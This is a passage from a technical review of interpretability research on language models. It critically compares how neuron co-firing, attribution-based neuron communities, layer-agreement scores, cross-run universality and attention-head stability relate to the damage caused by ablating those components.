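The Core's high overlap partly reflects how often its neurons fire. N2123 fires on all the tokens in question by definition, so if Balogh computed the overlaps on those tokens, N2123's overlap with any other neuron is that neuron's firing rate. The other four Core neurons also appear to fire about as often whether or not N2123 does, so they seem to be nearly always on rather than firing together specifically on difficult tokens. Balogh says that the Core's co-firing persists at six cutoffs, but the minimum overlap he gives across them is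 only 0.45.

He describes the Core as a constant offset that pushes predictions toward common words such as "the" and "and". If its output is close to constant, zeroing it mostly removes a fixed vector, and mean ablation would probably have hurt performance even less.

Removing the Core raises perplexity by 2.4% on tokens at low consensus levels and lowers it by 0.4% at high ones. These effects average out to the overall 0.2% increase if about a fifth of the tokens count as low. This pattern would fit the hedging described earlier, since N2123 is an entropy neuron, but nobody has checked whether hedging explains the Core as a whole.

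The tiers also partly compensate for each other. Removing each tier separately raises the loss by amounts that sum to 0.012 nats, but removing all 20 neurons at once raises it by 0.020 nats, so about 40% of the joint increase appears only when the tiers are removed together. Since this is the last layer, the extra increase has to come from the final LayerNorm and the curvature of the loss. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the true gap could be much smaller.

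### Communities of influential neurons

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups on a far larger scale in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts, mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia articles and mathematical text, and looked at the MLP neurons at the last token of each prompt.

They first scored every neuron by attribution. If $h$ is the neuron's activation and $\hat y$ is the model's top prediction, the score is

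$$\left| h \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h} \right|.$$

If the gradient stayed constant as the activation fell to zero, the log probability of $\hat y$ would change by exactly this amount. The score therefore estimates the size, but not the sign, of the effect of zeroing the neuron, and it takes little compute. For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

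They then built a graph that links two neurons if they often make the top five on the same prompts. Neurons that often make the top five will share many prompts by chance, so a link requires at least five shared prompts and a z-score of at least 8, meaning that the number of shared prompts is at least eight standard deviations above what the two neurons' individual frequencies predict. Suppose two neurons each make the top five on 1% of 10 million prompts. If they were unrelated, they would share about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32, so a link would require about 1,250.

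The Leiden algorithm then divided the graph into communities, which are groups of strongly linked neurons. A resolution setting determines roughly how strong the average link must be for a group to stay together, so higher settings give smaller groups. Shilov and colleagues used six settings and pooled the results. They removed 17 "always on" neurons, which rank in the top five on more than 20% of prompts, and discarded communities of more than 128 neurons.

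In the last step, Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on another 10 million prompts. For a given prompt and community, they zeroed different sets of MLP neurons at the last token, in some or all of the layers that contain the community's members, and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's prediction.

| Test | Neurons zeroed in the chosen layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
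| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

If the intact model was certain of its next token, a divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability fell to about 0.50, and a divergence of 0.2 means that it fell to about 0.82. The layer necessity test excludes predictions that don't depend on the chosen layers, because keeping any community would seem to preserve such predictions.

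One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an". Zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Keeping only the six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. Keeping only the four always-on neurons gave 3.15, less than zeroing the six alone. Without the community, the other neurons in those layers seem to make the prediction worse.

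Most predictions have no such explanation. On 10.3% of the held-out prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share fell to 8.7% when the same community had to account for at least four layers together, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. Communities of at most 16 neurons were enough for one layer on 6.7% of prompts. A community that passes accounts only for what certain layers contribute to a prediction, so even these predictions are only partly explained.

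Six random neurons are an easy baseline to beat, since almost any influential neurons would do more damage. In a smaller run, Shilov and colleagues also used a harder baseline. They shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, preserving each community's size and layers and how often each neuron appeared. The real communities covered 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled ones covered 2.91%, so grouping the influential neurons correctly more than tripled the coverage.

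These communities group neurons by their estimated influence on the model's prediction, not just by whether they fire together. A neuron can fire on every relevant prompt and never enter the graph, because its score also depends on how sensitive the prediction is to it. Ablation then tests whether these estimates of causal effect identify useful groups. A good result shows that shared influence on some prompts predicts how much ablating those neurons together harms performance on new prompts, but it can't show that shared activity predicts this.

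### Replaceable and indispensable members

A community can matter a great deal even if no single member does. Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the "an" community had passed and tested all 64 subsets of its members. In every test, they kept the other MLP neurons in those layers zeroed, except the always-on ones.

| Members of the "an" community kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
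| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
| All except those two and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| L14:11888 and L5:3846 only | 0.07 |
| L14:11888 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neuron 11888 in layer 14 (L14:11888) recovers most of the community's effect by itself, yet removing it from the full community changes almost nothing. Removing it together with L5:3846 raises the divergence by 0.59. Nearly all of that increase comes from the interaction between the two neurons, since removing either one alone has almost no effect. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting because the neurons make unequal but partly interchangeable contributions.

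Another community copies words from earlier in the text, such as a filename. It has seven members in four layers. Removing one of them, L23:6134, raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so the other six can't make up for its loss.

The same grouping method found both communities, so being attributed together doesn't show whether neurons can substitute for one another or depend on one another. However, these measurements were made with most other MLP neurons in the affected layers already removed, so potential backups there couldn't help. Removing L23:6134 from the intact model might therefore do less damage.

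### Neurons that agree with their layer

One can also compare a neuron with the output of its whole layer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, did this for the tokens of a chosen domain, such as programming. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who described the name movers.) At each token, they projected what a neuron writes onto the direction $\hat d$ of its layer's total output:

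$$e_j = a_j \,(w_{out}^j \cdot \hat d).$$

A positive value means that the neuron pushes the same way as the layer's output vector, and a negative value means that the neuron pushes against that vector. The values for all the neurons in a layer add up to the vector's length.

RACE ranks neurons by the mean of $e_j$ over the domain minus a margin for uncertainty, so a neuron ranks high only if its mean contribution is large, positive and precisely estimated. Wang and colleagues call this functional consistency, but with enough data the ranking depends mostly on the size of the mean. Their coding benchmark supplied 98,560 token positions, and the method treats neighbouring tokens as independent, so the margin is only about 0.5% of the standard deviation of $e_j$.

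They tested the ranking by zeroing the selected neurons and measuring accuracy. In one experiment with Qwen3-4B, they scored neurons on the coding benchmark MBPP+, excluded those that also scored highly on ordinary text, and zeroed the top 1% of MLP neurons in each layer. In another, they scored neurons on the maths benchmark MATH-500, used no such filter, and zeroed the top five in each layer. HumanEval+ is another coding benchmark and AMC is another maths benchmark, and neither was used for scoring.

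| Neurons ranked by | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 82.3% | 83.5% | 94.4% | 87.3% |
| RACE | 3.2% | 1.2% | 63.6% | 29.1% |
| Mean of $e_j$ alone | 5.8% | 2.4% | 57.4% | 35.1% |
| Mean size of activation | 11.4% | 12.2% | 92.0% | 80.6% |
| Mean of $e_j$ divided by its standard deviation | 83.3% | 84.8% | 93.8% | 80.6% |
| Steady opposition to the layer | 68.3% | 84.8% | 56.0% | 35.1% |

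The ratio of mean to standard deviation is the purest measure of consistency in the table, but removing the neurons it ranks highest had almost no effect, so consistency alone is a poor predictor of the effect of ablation. This may be because the ratio doesn't reflect the size of a neuron's contribution. A neuron whose contribution averages 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.002 has a ratio of 5, while one that averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1 has a ratio of only 1, even though its average contribution is a hundred times as large.

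In the maths experiment, removing neurons that steadily wrote against their layer's output did about as much damage as removing those that wrote with it. This result didn't hold in the other tests. With the filter for ordinary text in place, zeroing the top 1% of opposing neurons left MATH-500 accuracy at 95.6%, while zeroing RACE's neurons lowered it to 29.0%. Opposing neurons also mattered little in filtered tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. This may be because neurons that steadily oppose their layer do much the same thing on all text, so the filter excludes the important ones.

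The filter changes which neurons score highest. When Wang and colleagues scored neurons on code without it and zeroed the top five in each layer, perplexity rose by 264% on MBPP+ and by 741% on Wikipedia text. The model evidently needs the neurons that agree with their layer on code even more for other text. When they used the filter and zeroed the top 1%, perplexity rose by 77% on MBPP+ and by 3% on Wikipedia text. The experiments compare scoring rules with one another but not with random selection, so they are better evidence of which rule selects more important neurons than of how important those neurons are.

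Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that models add by representing each number as a point on a helix, with some coordinates that repeat at fixed intervals (every ten numbers, for example) and one that grows steadily. Neurons whose activity fitted this pattern better tended to have larger effects on the answer. A good fit means that a neuron carries information the task requires, whereas neurons can fire together without carrying such information. But measuring the fit requires a fairly exact theory of the task, which nobody has for most of what language models do.

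Shilov and colleagues found that attribution picks out many of the neurons that an earlier study had identified as helping with addition in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The earlier study found them by checking whether their output weights line up with a subspace used for arithmetic. The 40 neurons with the highest attribution scores in that layer included 17 of the 28 already identified for plain addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

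### Neurons that several tasks share

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* compares tasks by the neurons they use. The researchers ran 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning) on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They paired each problem with an altered version that has a different answer, such as "86 + 16" for "86 + 15". They then scored each neuron by how much its activation changed between the two versions, multiplied by how sensitive the answer was to that activation, and kept the top 0.1%.

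For two tasks in the same domain, these sets had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9%, meaning they shared about 23% of their neurons. For tasks in different domains, the overlap was 3.0%, or about 6% of their neurons. Both overlaps are well above the roughly 0.05% expected for two random sets of this size.

The researchers then ablated the top neurons for one task while the model worked on another. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. Higher overlap went with more damage in every domain, but the effect was uneven:

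| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Accuracy drop within the domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

For social reasoning, the difference between the two drops wasn't statistically significant. The physical tasks shared more neurons with each other than the language tasks did, but ablating one physical task's neurons did less damage to the others. Overlap therefore predicts the broad pattern better than it predicts the size of the damage.

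Part of the agreement between overlap and damage comes from the experiment's design. In the main experiment, ablation replaced each activation with its value from the altered problem, which pushes the model toward a wrong answer. If two tasks share many high-scoring neurons, replacing them is almost bound to hurt both. Less misleading substitutes did less damage. In Qwen2.5-32B, the drop within formal reasoning was 32.9 points with values from the altered problem, 8.0 with means and 6.2 with zeros. The contrast with other domains remained.

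The overlap also depended on the cutoff for selecting neurons. With the top 0.05% of neurons, tasks in the same domain overlapped 5.4 times as much as tasks in different domains, but with the top 5% the ratio was only 1.4. As in the other studies, most of the link between how widely neurons are shared and how much the model needs them is in a small number of neurons that attribution had already identified as influential.

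### Activity, direction and sensitivity

The scores differ mainly in how much they include of what makes a neuron costly to remove. Let $g$ be the gradient of the correct token's log probability with respect to the residual stream just after the neuron's layer. It describes how a small change in the stream would affect the prediction. For a small contribution, the rise in log loss from zeroing neuron $j$ at a token is approximately

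$$C_j \approx a_j \,(w_{out}^j \cdot g).$$

Co-firing depends only on the activations $a_j$, and often only on whether they exceed a cutoff. RACE also uses each neuron's output direction, but replaces $g$ with the direction of the layer's own output. This avoids computing gradients and should work as long as the layer's output points in a useful direction. Attribution uses all three quantities, though Shilov and colleagues calculate it for the model's top prediction, which isn't always the correct token.

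Balogh's Core shows why the first two quantities aren't enough. Its neurons fire strongly and write long vectors, but their effect on the loss is positive at some tokens and negative at others, so the average effect is small.

Shilov and colleagues tested this more directly by repeating their search with different scores for choosing the top five neurons in each layer. They used the same causal tests and 852,263 evaluation prompts each time.

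| Score for choosing neurons | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |
| Activation × length of output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |

This is the closest to a large-scale test of co-firing alone, and the groups based only on activation did slightly worse than the shuffled ones. Multiplying by the length of the output vector hardly helped, so the missing factor was mainly sensitivity. Co-firing may still carry information about which neurons belong together. The shuffled communities consist of neurons that attribution had selected, so their members are influential even when the grouping is wrong. A fairer baseline would shuffle the activation-based communities. Also, two neurons can be closely correlated without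 either being among the five most active in its layer.

Gradient-based scores don't always find the neurons a model needs most, either. In the filtered experiments by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B scored 23.8% on MBPP+ without the neurons chosen by activation times gradient, and 3.2% without those chosen by RACE. On MATH-500 the two results were nearly equal, at 30.8% and 29.0%. When scores are averaged over a whole domain, the layer's output may be a good enough substitute for the gradient at each token.

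Gradients are least reliable when neurons are redundant. In the earlier example, two identical neurons each add 3 to a margin of 6. The gradient is 0.0025 nats per unit of margin, so the attribution estimate for removing either neuron is a loss increase of 0.007 nats. Removing one actually raises the loss by 0.046 nats, and removing both raises it by 0.691, nearly 50 times the sum of the two estimates. Shilov and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using attribution only to rank neurons within each layer, then measuring the damage from removing whole groups.

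## Neurons and heads that reappear in separately trained models

Co-firing, RACE and attribution all score neurons using a single model. But the idea that agreement shows what a task requires mostly concerns components that reappear when researchers retrain the same architecture from different random starting weights. Two studies have tested that idea with ablation, and their results seem to conflict. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found that zeroing the neurons that recur across training runs does much more damage than zeroing the others. Bali and colleagues found a weak tendency in the opposite direction for attention heads, at least in the deeper layers.

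### Excess correlation

Nandan and colleagues borrowed their measure of agreement from Gurnee and colleagues, who score a neuron $i$ by

$$E_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{m=1}^{K}\,(r_m - b_m).$$

Here $K$ is the number of other training runs, and $r_m$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and its best match in run $m$. The baseline $b_m$ is the correlation with the best match found after multiplying each layer's activations in that run by a random matrix, which roughly rotates them. Each column of the rotated layer is a random blend of all the layer's neurons, so the layer holds the same information but no column corresponds to a single neuron. The difference between the two terms, called the excess correlation, is large only if some individual neuron matches $i$ much better than the random blends do.

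A low excess correlation doesn't prove that a neuron has no counterpart in the other run. Suppose a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.85. If the best random blend reaches 0.30, the excess is 0.55. But if many neurons in the other run's layer track the same signal, the best random blend might reach 0.60, and the excess would be only 0.25 even though the match is just as close.

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, a cutoff they acknowledge is arbitrary. Using 100 million tokens and five training runs of each model, they found that between 1% and 5% of neurons were universal. The share was 1.3% in GPT-2 Medium (1,253 of 98,304 neurons), about the same in Pythia-160M, and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. They suggest that the share may fall as models grow, but they didn't have separately trained copies of larger models to check this. GPT-2 Small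 also has more neurons with similar weights than the other two models do, so it may be an unusually favourable model for finding universal neurons.

Universal neurons differ from others in the same layer in ways that probably affect how much ablating them harms the model. Besides their larger weights, they have strongly negative biases, so they are usually off but occasionally fire very strongly. The inputs to other neurons tend to follow a bell curve. Many universal neurons also do something easy to describe. Those in the first two layers often respond to one word or word piece, and 18 of the 26 letters each have their own neuron. Some in layers 4 to 6 respond to the previous token. In the later layers, nearly all universal neurons raise or lower the scores of some set of tokens, such as years.

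This makes it plausible that the model needs them, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't test whether ablating universal neurons hurts performance more than ablating other neurons. They also saw that ablation results could mislead, because the previous-token neurons suggest that a model has many redundant routes for the same information.

### Zeroing the universal neurons

Nandan and colleagues made that comparison using five GPT-2 Small models, apparently the same five that Gurnee and colleagues had studied, at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through training. They recorded activations on 5 million tokens and counted universal neurons at three cutoffs.

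| Training steps | Universal at a cutoff of 0.4 | Universal at 0.5 | Universal at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At the 0.5 cutoff, about 85% of the growth in universal neurons came before step 200,000, though the paper describes the growth as steady. The number of universal neurons depends far more on the cutoff than on the amount of training. Moving the cutoff by 0.1 in either direction roughly doubles or halves the number, as one would expect if universality is a matter of degree.

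The shares are a little higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found, perhaps partly because Nandan and colleagues use a looser definition. They apply the cutoff to each pair of models, so a neuron can qualify for one pair even if its average over all the other models is below the cutoff.

Over 80% of universal neurons stayed universal from one training checkpoint to the next, and over 90% did in the last two layers. Persistence was lowest in layers 2 to 5. Some of the neurons that stopped counting as universal were probably hovering around the cutoff, so these figures likely understate how stable the neurons are.

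For the ablation, they zeroed the outputs of the universal neurons, then those of the non-universal neurons, and measured the change in loss and the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. Removing all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially and raised the loss. Removing all the non-universal neurons, they write, "produces minimal change across all checkpoints and models". The pattern was the same at cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6. They conclude that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned.

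### A control that is hard to believe

The non-universal neurons, which serve as the control group, make up about 94% of the total. GPT-2 Small has roughly 34,800 of them and 2,100 universal neurons. If every neuron mattered equally and the effects of removing them simply added up, removing the non-universal group would harm predictions 16.5 times as much as removing the universal one. Taken literally, the experiment shows that a GPT-2 model can lose 94% of its neurons in every layer and still predict almost as before.

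That would be the strongest result in the literature on agreement and importance, because the universal neurons would be nearly sufficient as well as necessary. It is also hard to reconcile with other results. Removing the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small raised the loss about eight times as much as removing the 20 neurons in Balogh's three tiers, although those 20 write most of the layer's output on the tokens he used to sort them. The layer's usefulness therefore seems to be spread over many neurons. If the 5.71% share applied to every layer, about 175 of this layer's 3,072 neurons would be universal, and they would have to supply nearly all of the remaining benefit.

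The properties Gurnee and colleagues reported make the result even more surprising. Universal neurons are off most of the time, so setting them to zero changes little on most tokens. The other neurons are active more often, so zeroing all of them should remove a lot from the residual stream at nearly every position. Even if none of what was removed carried useful information, later layers would receive inputs unlike any they received in training.

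The control group may have been a sample of non-universal neurons, matched in size to the universal group. The method section mentions "control (non-universal) neurons", but the results and the appendix refer to all non-universal neurons. The paper gives no group sizes, doesn't mention sampling, and doesn't link to any code. It presents the ablation results only as charts. Comparing model a with the other four gives four different sets of universal neurons, and the paper doesn't explain whether the ablation uses each set separately, only the neurons common to all four, or every neuron that appears in any of them.

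If the control was a sample of the same size, the finding is believable but much more modest. It would mean that universal neurons matter more than an equal number of others, which might simply be because they have larger weights and so write longer vectors when they fire. Ruling this out would take repeated draws of control neurons matched for layer, firing rate and output size. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that in one Pythia model, the effect of ablating a random set of heads, matched by layer, depended mostly on which heads were drawn, and recommends at least five draws when effects are large.

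Much of the damage seems to come from the first layer. When Nandan and colleagues ablated universal neurons one layer at a time, ablating those in the first layer raised the loss and the KL divergence far more than ablating those in any deeper layer. This fits with the single-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in the first layer. They suggest that these neurons add information about a token that its embedding lacks. Every later layer receives their output, so removing them disturbs all the layers that follow.

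The first layer can't explain the entire result, because Nandan and colleagues report that ablating universal neurons also did more damage than ablating non-universal ones within individual layers. Comparing neurons within a layer is the right way to separate universality from depth, but this test has the same problem as the main experiment. It again compares ablating all the universal neurons in a layer with ablating all the others, and finds that ablating the others often has a negligible effect.

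### How stable attention heads are

Bali and colleagues studied attention heads and trained far more models. They varied the number of layers (2, 4 or 8), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), whether the model had MLP layers, and which of two optimizers (rules for updating the weights during training) they used. They trained each of the 24 configurations 50 times from different random starts. They also trained two versions of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, five times each, for a total of 1,210 models.

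They calculate the stability of a head $h$ in one chosen run, which they call the anchor, in four steps.

1. On a prompt $p$, compare its attention pattern with that of a head $k$ in the same layer of another run $n$, using the cosine similarity $s_{hk}^{n}(p)$ of the flattened patterns.
2. Average over 100 prompts to get $\bar s_{hk}^{\,n}$.
3. Keep the best match in that run, $\max_k \bar s_{hk}^{\,n}$.
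4. Average the best matches over the other $N-1$ runs:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_k\, \bar s_{hk}^{\,n}.$$

If a head's best match scores 0.9 in one run and 0.7 in another, its stability over those two runs is 0.8. Two heads in the anchor may share the same best match, so high stability scores don't mean that each head has a distinct match.

In most of the deeper models, stability was high in the early layers, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. In one model with 8 layers of 8 heads, stability dropped from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. The least stable layer in the 8- and 12-layer models was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through. Searching every layer for a head's match raised the scores slightly but didn't change the pattern. Most heads still had their best match in the same layer, though heads in the middle layers matched with neighbouring layers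 more often. Gurnee and colleagues similarly found that a neuron's best match in another run tends to be at about the same depth.

Unlike excess correlation, stability is not corrected for chance, so a score of 1.0 in the first layer is suspect. If all the heads in a layer attend in nearly the same way, any head will match any other, and every head will look stable. Commonness, the average similarity between a head and the others in its own layer, follows the same curve as stability. Heads within a layer are alike in the early and late layers and most distinct in the middle.

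Suppose random pairs of heads in one layer have an average similarity of 0.90 and the best match across runs is 0.95, while in another layer the figures are 0.30 and 0.70. The first layer gets the higher stability score, but subtracting the average from the best match, as a rough equivalent of the rotated baseline, gives 0.05 for the first layer and 0.40 for the second. Bali and colleagues don't make this correction, so some of the dip in the middle may just mean that heads there have more varied patterns. Stability also fell sharply as they lengthened prompts from 5 to 50 words, which one would expect if very short prompts leave heads little room to differ.

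#### Weight decay and stability

The two optimizers were Adam and AdamW, which makes the same kind of update as Adam but also shrinks the weights slightly at every step (a form of weight decay). Heads trained with AdamW were clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP layers. In the 2- and 4-layer models with MLP layers, the gains were small. AdamW also narrowed the gap between the most and least stable layers, but it did not move the dip.

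Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because they noticed that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. Query weights are one of the two sets of weights a head uses to score how relevant each position is. Across layers, the correlations between stability and the size of these weights were −0.51 and −0.82 for the two versions of GPT-2 Small, and ranged from −0.03 to −0.84 for the 8-layer models. The 2-layer models can't be used to test this pattern, because two points always give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1.

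Smaller query weights could explain at least part of this. If a head's query weights shrank to zero, then, bias terms aside, all positions would get the same relevance score and the head would attend to them evenly, so any two such heads would have identical patterns. Shrinking the query weights should therefore tend to make patterns flatter and more alike, whether or not the heads have learned the same thing. Alternatively, weight decay may guide different runs to the same solution, as it can in the linear networks that Braun and colleagues analysed. A stability score corrected for commonness would help to distinguish these explanations.

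Changing the optimizer to AdamW made heads considerably more stable but left perplexity on held-out text nearly unchanged, so a model can evidently perform about as well with less reproducible heads. Bali and colleagues also found the residual stream to be more stable than the heads that write to it, which suggests that different heads can together produce similar results. But they measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, and 0.9 on one scale isn't obviously more agreement than 0.8 on the other.

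### Stability and ablation cost within a layer

Bali and colleagues tested whether a head's stability predicts the damage from removing it. In the anchor run, they set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the rise in perplexity on their 100 prompts. They then calculated, for each layer, the correlation between the heads' stability and this rise. A negative correlation means that removing the less stable heads in that layer tends to raise perplexity more.

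They describe these correlations as small and somewhat noisy, but they see a negative trend across layers and take it to mean that unstable heads matter more in deeper layers. In their conclusion, they go further and suggest that the components most critical to performance may be the hardest to replicate.

Small correlations within a layer are weak evidence because each layer has so few heads. To differ from zero at the 5% level, a single layer's correlation must exceed about 0.71 in absolute value with 8 heads, 0.58 with 12 and 0.50 with 16. Testing several layers makes it more likely that one will pass this threshold by chance. In a model with 8 layers and no real relationship, the chance that at least one does is about 34%.

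But the claim is about a trend across layers, which can be real even if no single layer's correlation is statistically significant. When a head's stability is unrelated to how much the model needs it, the correlation across $H$ heads still varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{H-1}$, which is 0.38 for 8 heads. We can use this to estimate how far a straight line fitted to the correlations in one model's layers would have to fall before chance became an unlikely explanation.

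| Model | Correlation needed in one layer | Fall needed from first layer to last |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 8 heads each | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 8 layers, 16 heads each | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 12 layers, 12 heads each | 0.58 | 0.54 |

A line that fell by 0.80 would have to run from, say, +0.4 to −0.4, and those correlations aren't small. So the trend in any one model is probably indistinguishable from noise. A consistent slope across many models would be better evidence. If the slope were negative in all ten of the 8- and 12-layer configurations, the odds of this by chance would be about 1 in 1,000. Bali and colleagues show plots for the different configurations but don't report such a test.

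They could settle this without training new models. The ablation uses only one run of each configuration, but they have 50 runs of most of them and have released the weights. Averaging the correlations over 50 runs would cut the noise by a factor of about seven, so in a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, a fall of about 0.11 would be enough.

The measurements could also be more precise. The prompts were meant to be 15 to 80 tokens long, so the test set has at most about 8,000 tokens, a small fraction of what Balogh or Rushing and Nanda used. Removing one head usually changes the loss very little, and errors from a small sample can hide any relationship. In a layer of eight heads, a single head whose removal raises the loss unusually much can also determine the correlation.

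Even if the trend is real, it wouldn't support the broader conclusion about the most critical components, because each correlation compares a head only with others in its own layer. The least stable heads in the model are in the middle layers, while the trend concerns deeper layers, where heads are generally more stable. In a layer where every head scores close to 1, even the least stable heads match their counterparts almost perfectly.

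### Why the two results differ

The two studies differ in so many ways that they don't really contradict each other.

| | Nandan and colleagues | Bali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Neurons | Attention heads |
| What must match | Activations | Attention patterns |
| Correction for chance | Rotated copy of the other model | None |
| Components removed | Whole groups together | One at a time |
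| Comparison | Universal neurons with the rest | Heads within the same layer |
| Costlier to remove | Universal neurons | Less stable heads, weakly, in deeper layers |

Removing components in groups instead of one at a time could by itself reverse the result. Universal neurons often have near duplicates in the same model, and zeroing all the universal neurons removes the duplicates too. In the earlier pair of identical neurons, which each add 3 to the margin, removing one raises the loss by 0.046 nats and removing both raises it by 0.691. If two unrelated neurons each add 0.5 to the margin on different tokens, and the rest of the model adds nothing, removing either one raises the loss on its token by 0.219 nats, and removing both raises the total loss by 0.438. An unrelated neuron therefore looks nearly five times as important as a duplicate when neurons are removed singly, but the duplicates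 matter more as a pair. Nandan and colleagues don't report results for removing universal neurons one at a time, so their result doesn't show that a neuron's universality predicts how much the loss rises when only that neuron is removed.

Differences between layers could have a similar effect. Suppose two heads in the first layer have stabilities of 0.98 and 1.00, and removing them raises the loss by 0.5 and 0.4 nats respectively. Two heads in the fifth layer have stabilities of 0.65 and 0.75, and removing them raises the loss by 0.2 and 0.1 nats. Removing the less stable head raises the loss more within each layer, but over the model as a whole, removing the more stable heads does. Nandan and colleagues' total includes the outsized first layer, whereas Bali and colleagues' correlations exclude all differences between layers. Layer differences can't be the full explanation if Nandan and colleagues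 are right that removing universal neurons also raises the loss more within each layer.

The most important factor may be what the two scores measure. A neuron's output direction is fixed, and its activation determines the rest of what it writes at a given token. Two neurons with closely correlated activations therefore write strongly at the same tokens. An attention pattern shows where a head reads but not what it writes.

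The scores also treat inactive components in opposite ways. A neuron gets a high excess correlation only if its activation varies in a distinctive way that a single neuron in another model reproduces. Gurnee and colleagues found that such neurons tend to have large weights and to fire rarely but strongly. A head can get a high stability score by doing almost nothing, because idle heads that keep attending to the first token match one another in any run, and removing one has very little effect. Enough heads like this in the deeper layers would produce the negative correlations that Bali and colleagues describe, even if the unstable heads there were of ordinary importance. Repeating their analysis with heads matched for output size would show whether this is the reason.

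## Attention head similarity and the effect of removing heads

Removing an attention head often makes a model only slightly worse. Two studies of translation models made this well known in 2019, and the usual explanation since then has been redundancy. But a head may be dispensable because it does little or because another head does the same job, so we need separate evidence to tell whether the dispensable heads are the ones that resemble other heads.

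### The 2019 removal studies

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zero-ablated heads in two trained models. The first was an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads in every attention layer. Its encoder reads the source sentence, and its decoder writes the translation. The second was BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They scored translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

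Removing the translation model's 96 encoder heads one at a time changed BLEU significantly in only eight cases, and four of those were increases. The largest fall was 0.53, from a baseline of 36.05. Removing all but the best head in a layer never lowered BERT's accuracy significantly, and it did little harm in most layers of the translation model. The clear exception was the last layer of encoder-decoder attention, where it lowered BLEU by 13.56.

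To remove heads across a whole model, they needed an order. They multiplied each head's output by a variable $\xi_h$, equal to 1 in the intact model and 0 after ablation, and scored the head by how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to that variable:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right|.$$

Removing heads in order from the lowest score caused no noticeable harm until about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's were gone. Performance then dropped sharply. Ordering the heads by how much performance fell when each was removed alone worked less well, an early sign that these individual drops don't simply add up.

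Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, gave each encoder head in an English–Russian model a gate and added a training penalty for open gates. They pruned 38 of 48 heads this way and lost only 0.15 BLEU. The heads with specialised roles, many of them linguistically interpretable, were pruned last. Training continues while the gates close, so the remaining heads can adapt. This probably explains part of why they could prune more heads than Michel and colleagues, who pruned 20% without retraining.

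The two results are easy to confuse. Michel and colleagues found that most heads had to be kept, but a review by Kadem and Zheng (2026), *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, cites both results for the claim that most heads can be removed without catastrophic loss.

They also found that dispensable heads emerge during training. When they removed heads from a smaller German–English model after the first two epochs (passes through the training data), performance fell in proportion to the number removed, so most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the BLEU score.

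### Dispensable heads needn't be duplicates

Michel and colleagues call a head "redundant given the rest of the model" if the model performs about as well without it. This defines redundancy by the effect of removal, so using their result as evidence that similar heads can be removed with little harm would be circular. The head might have a duplicate, but it might also be idle, or later components might compensate for its removal. The test might also not measure what the head contributes, but this can't fully explain the result, since the effects of removing each head on two different test sets had a correlation above 0.5.

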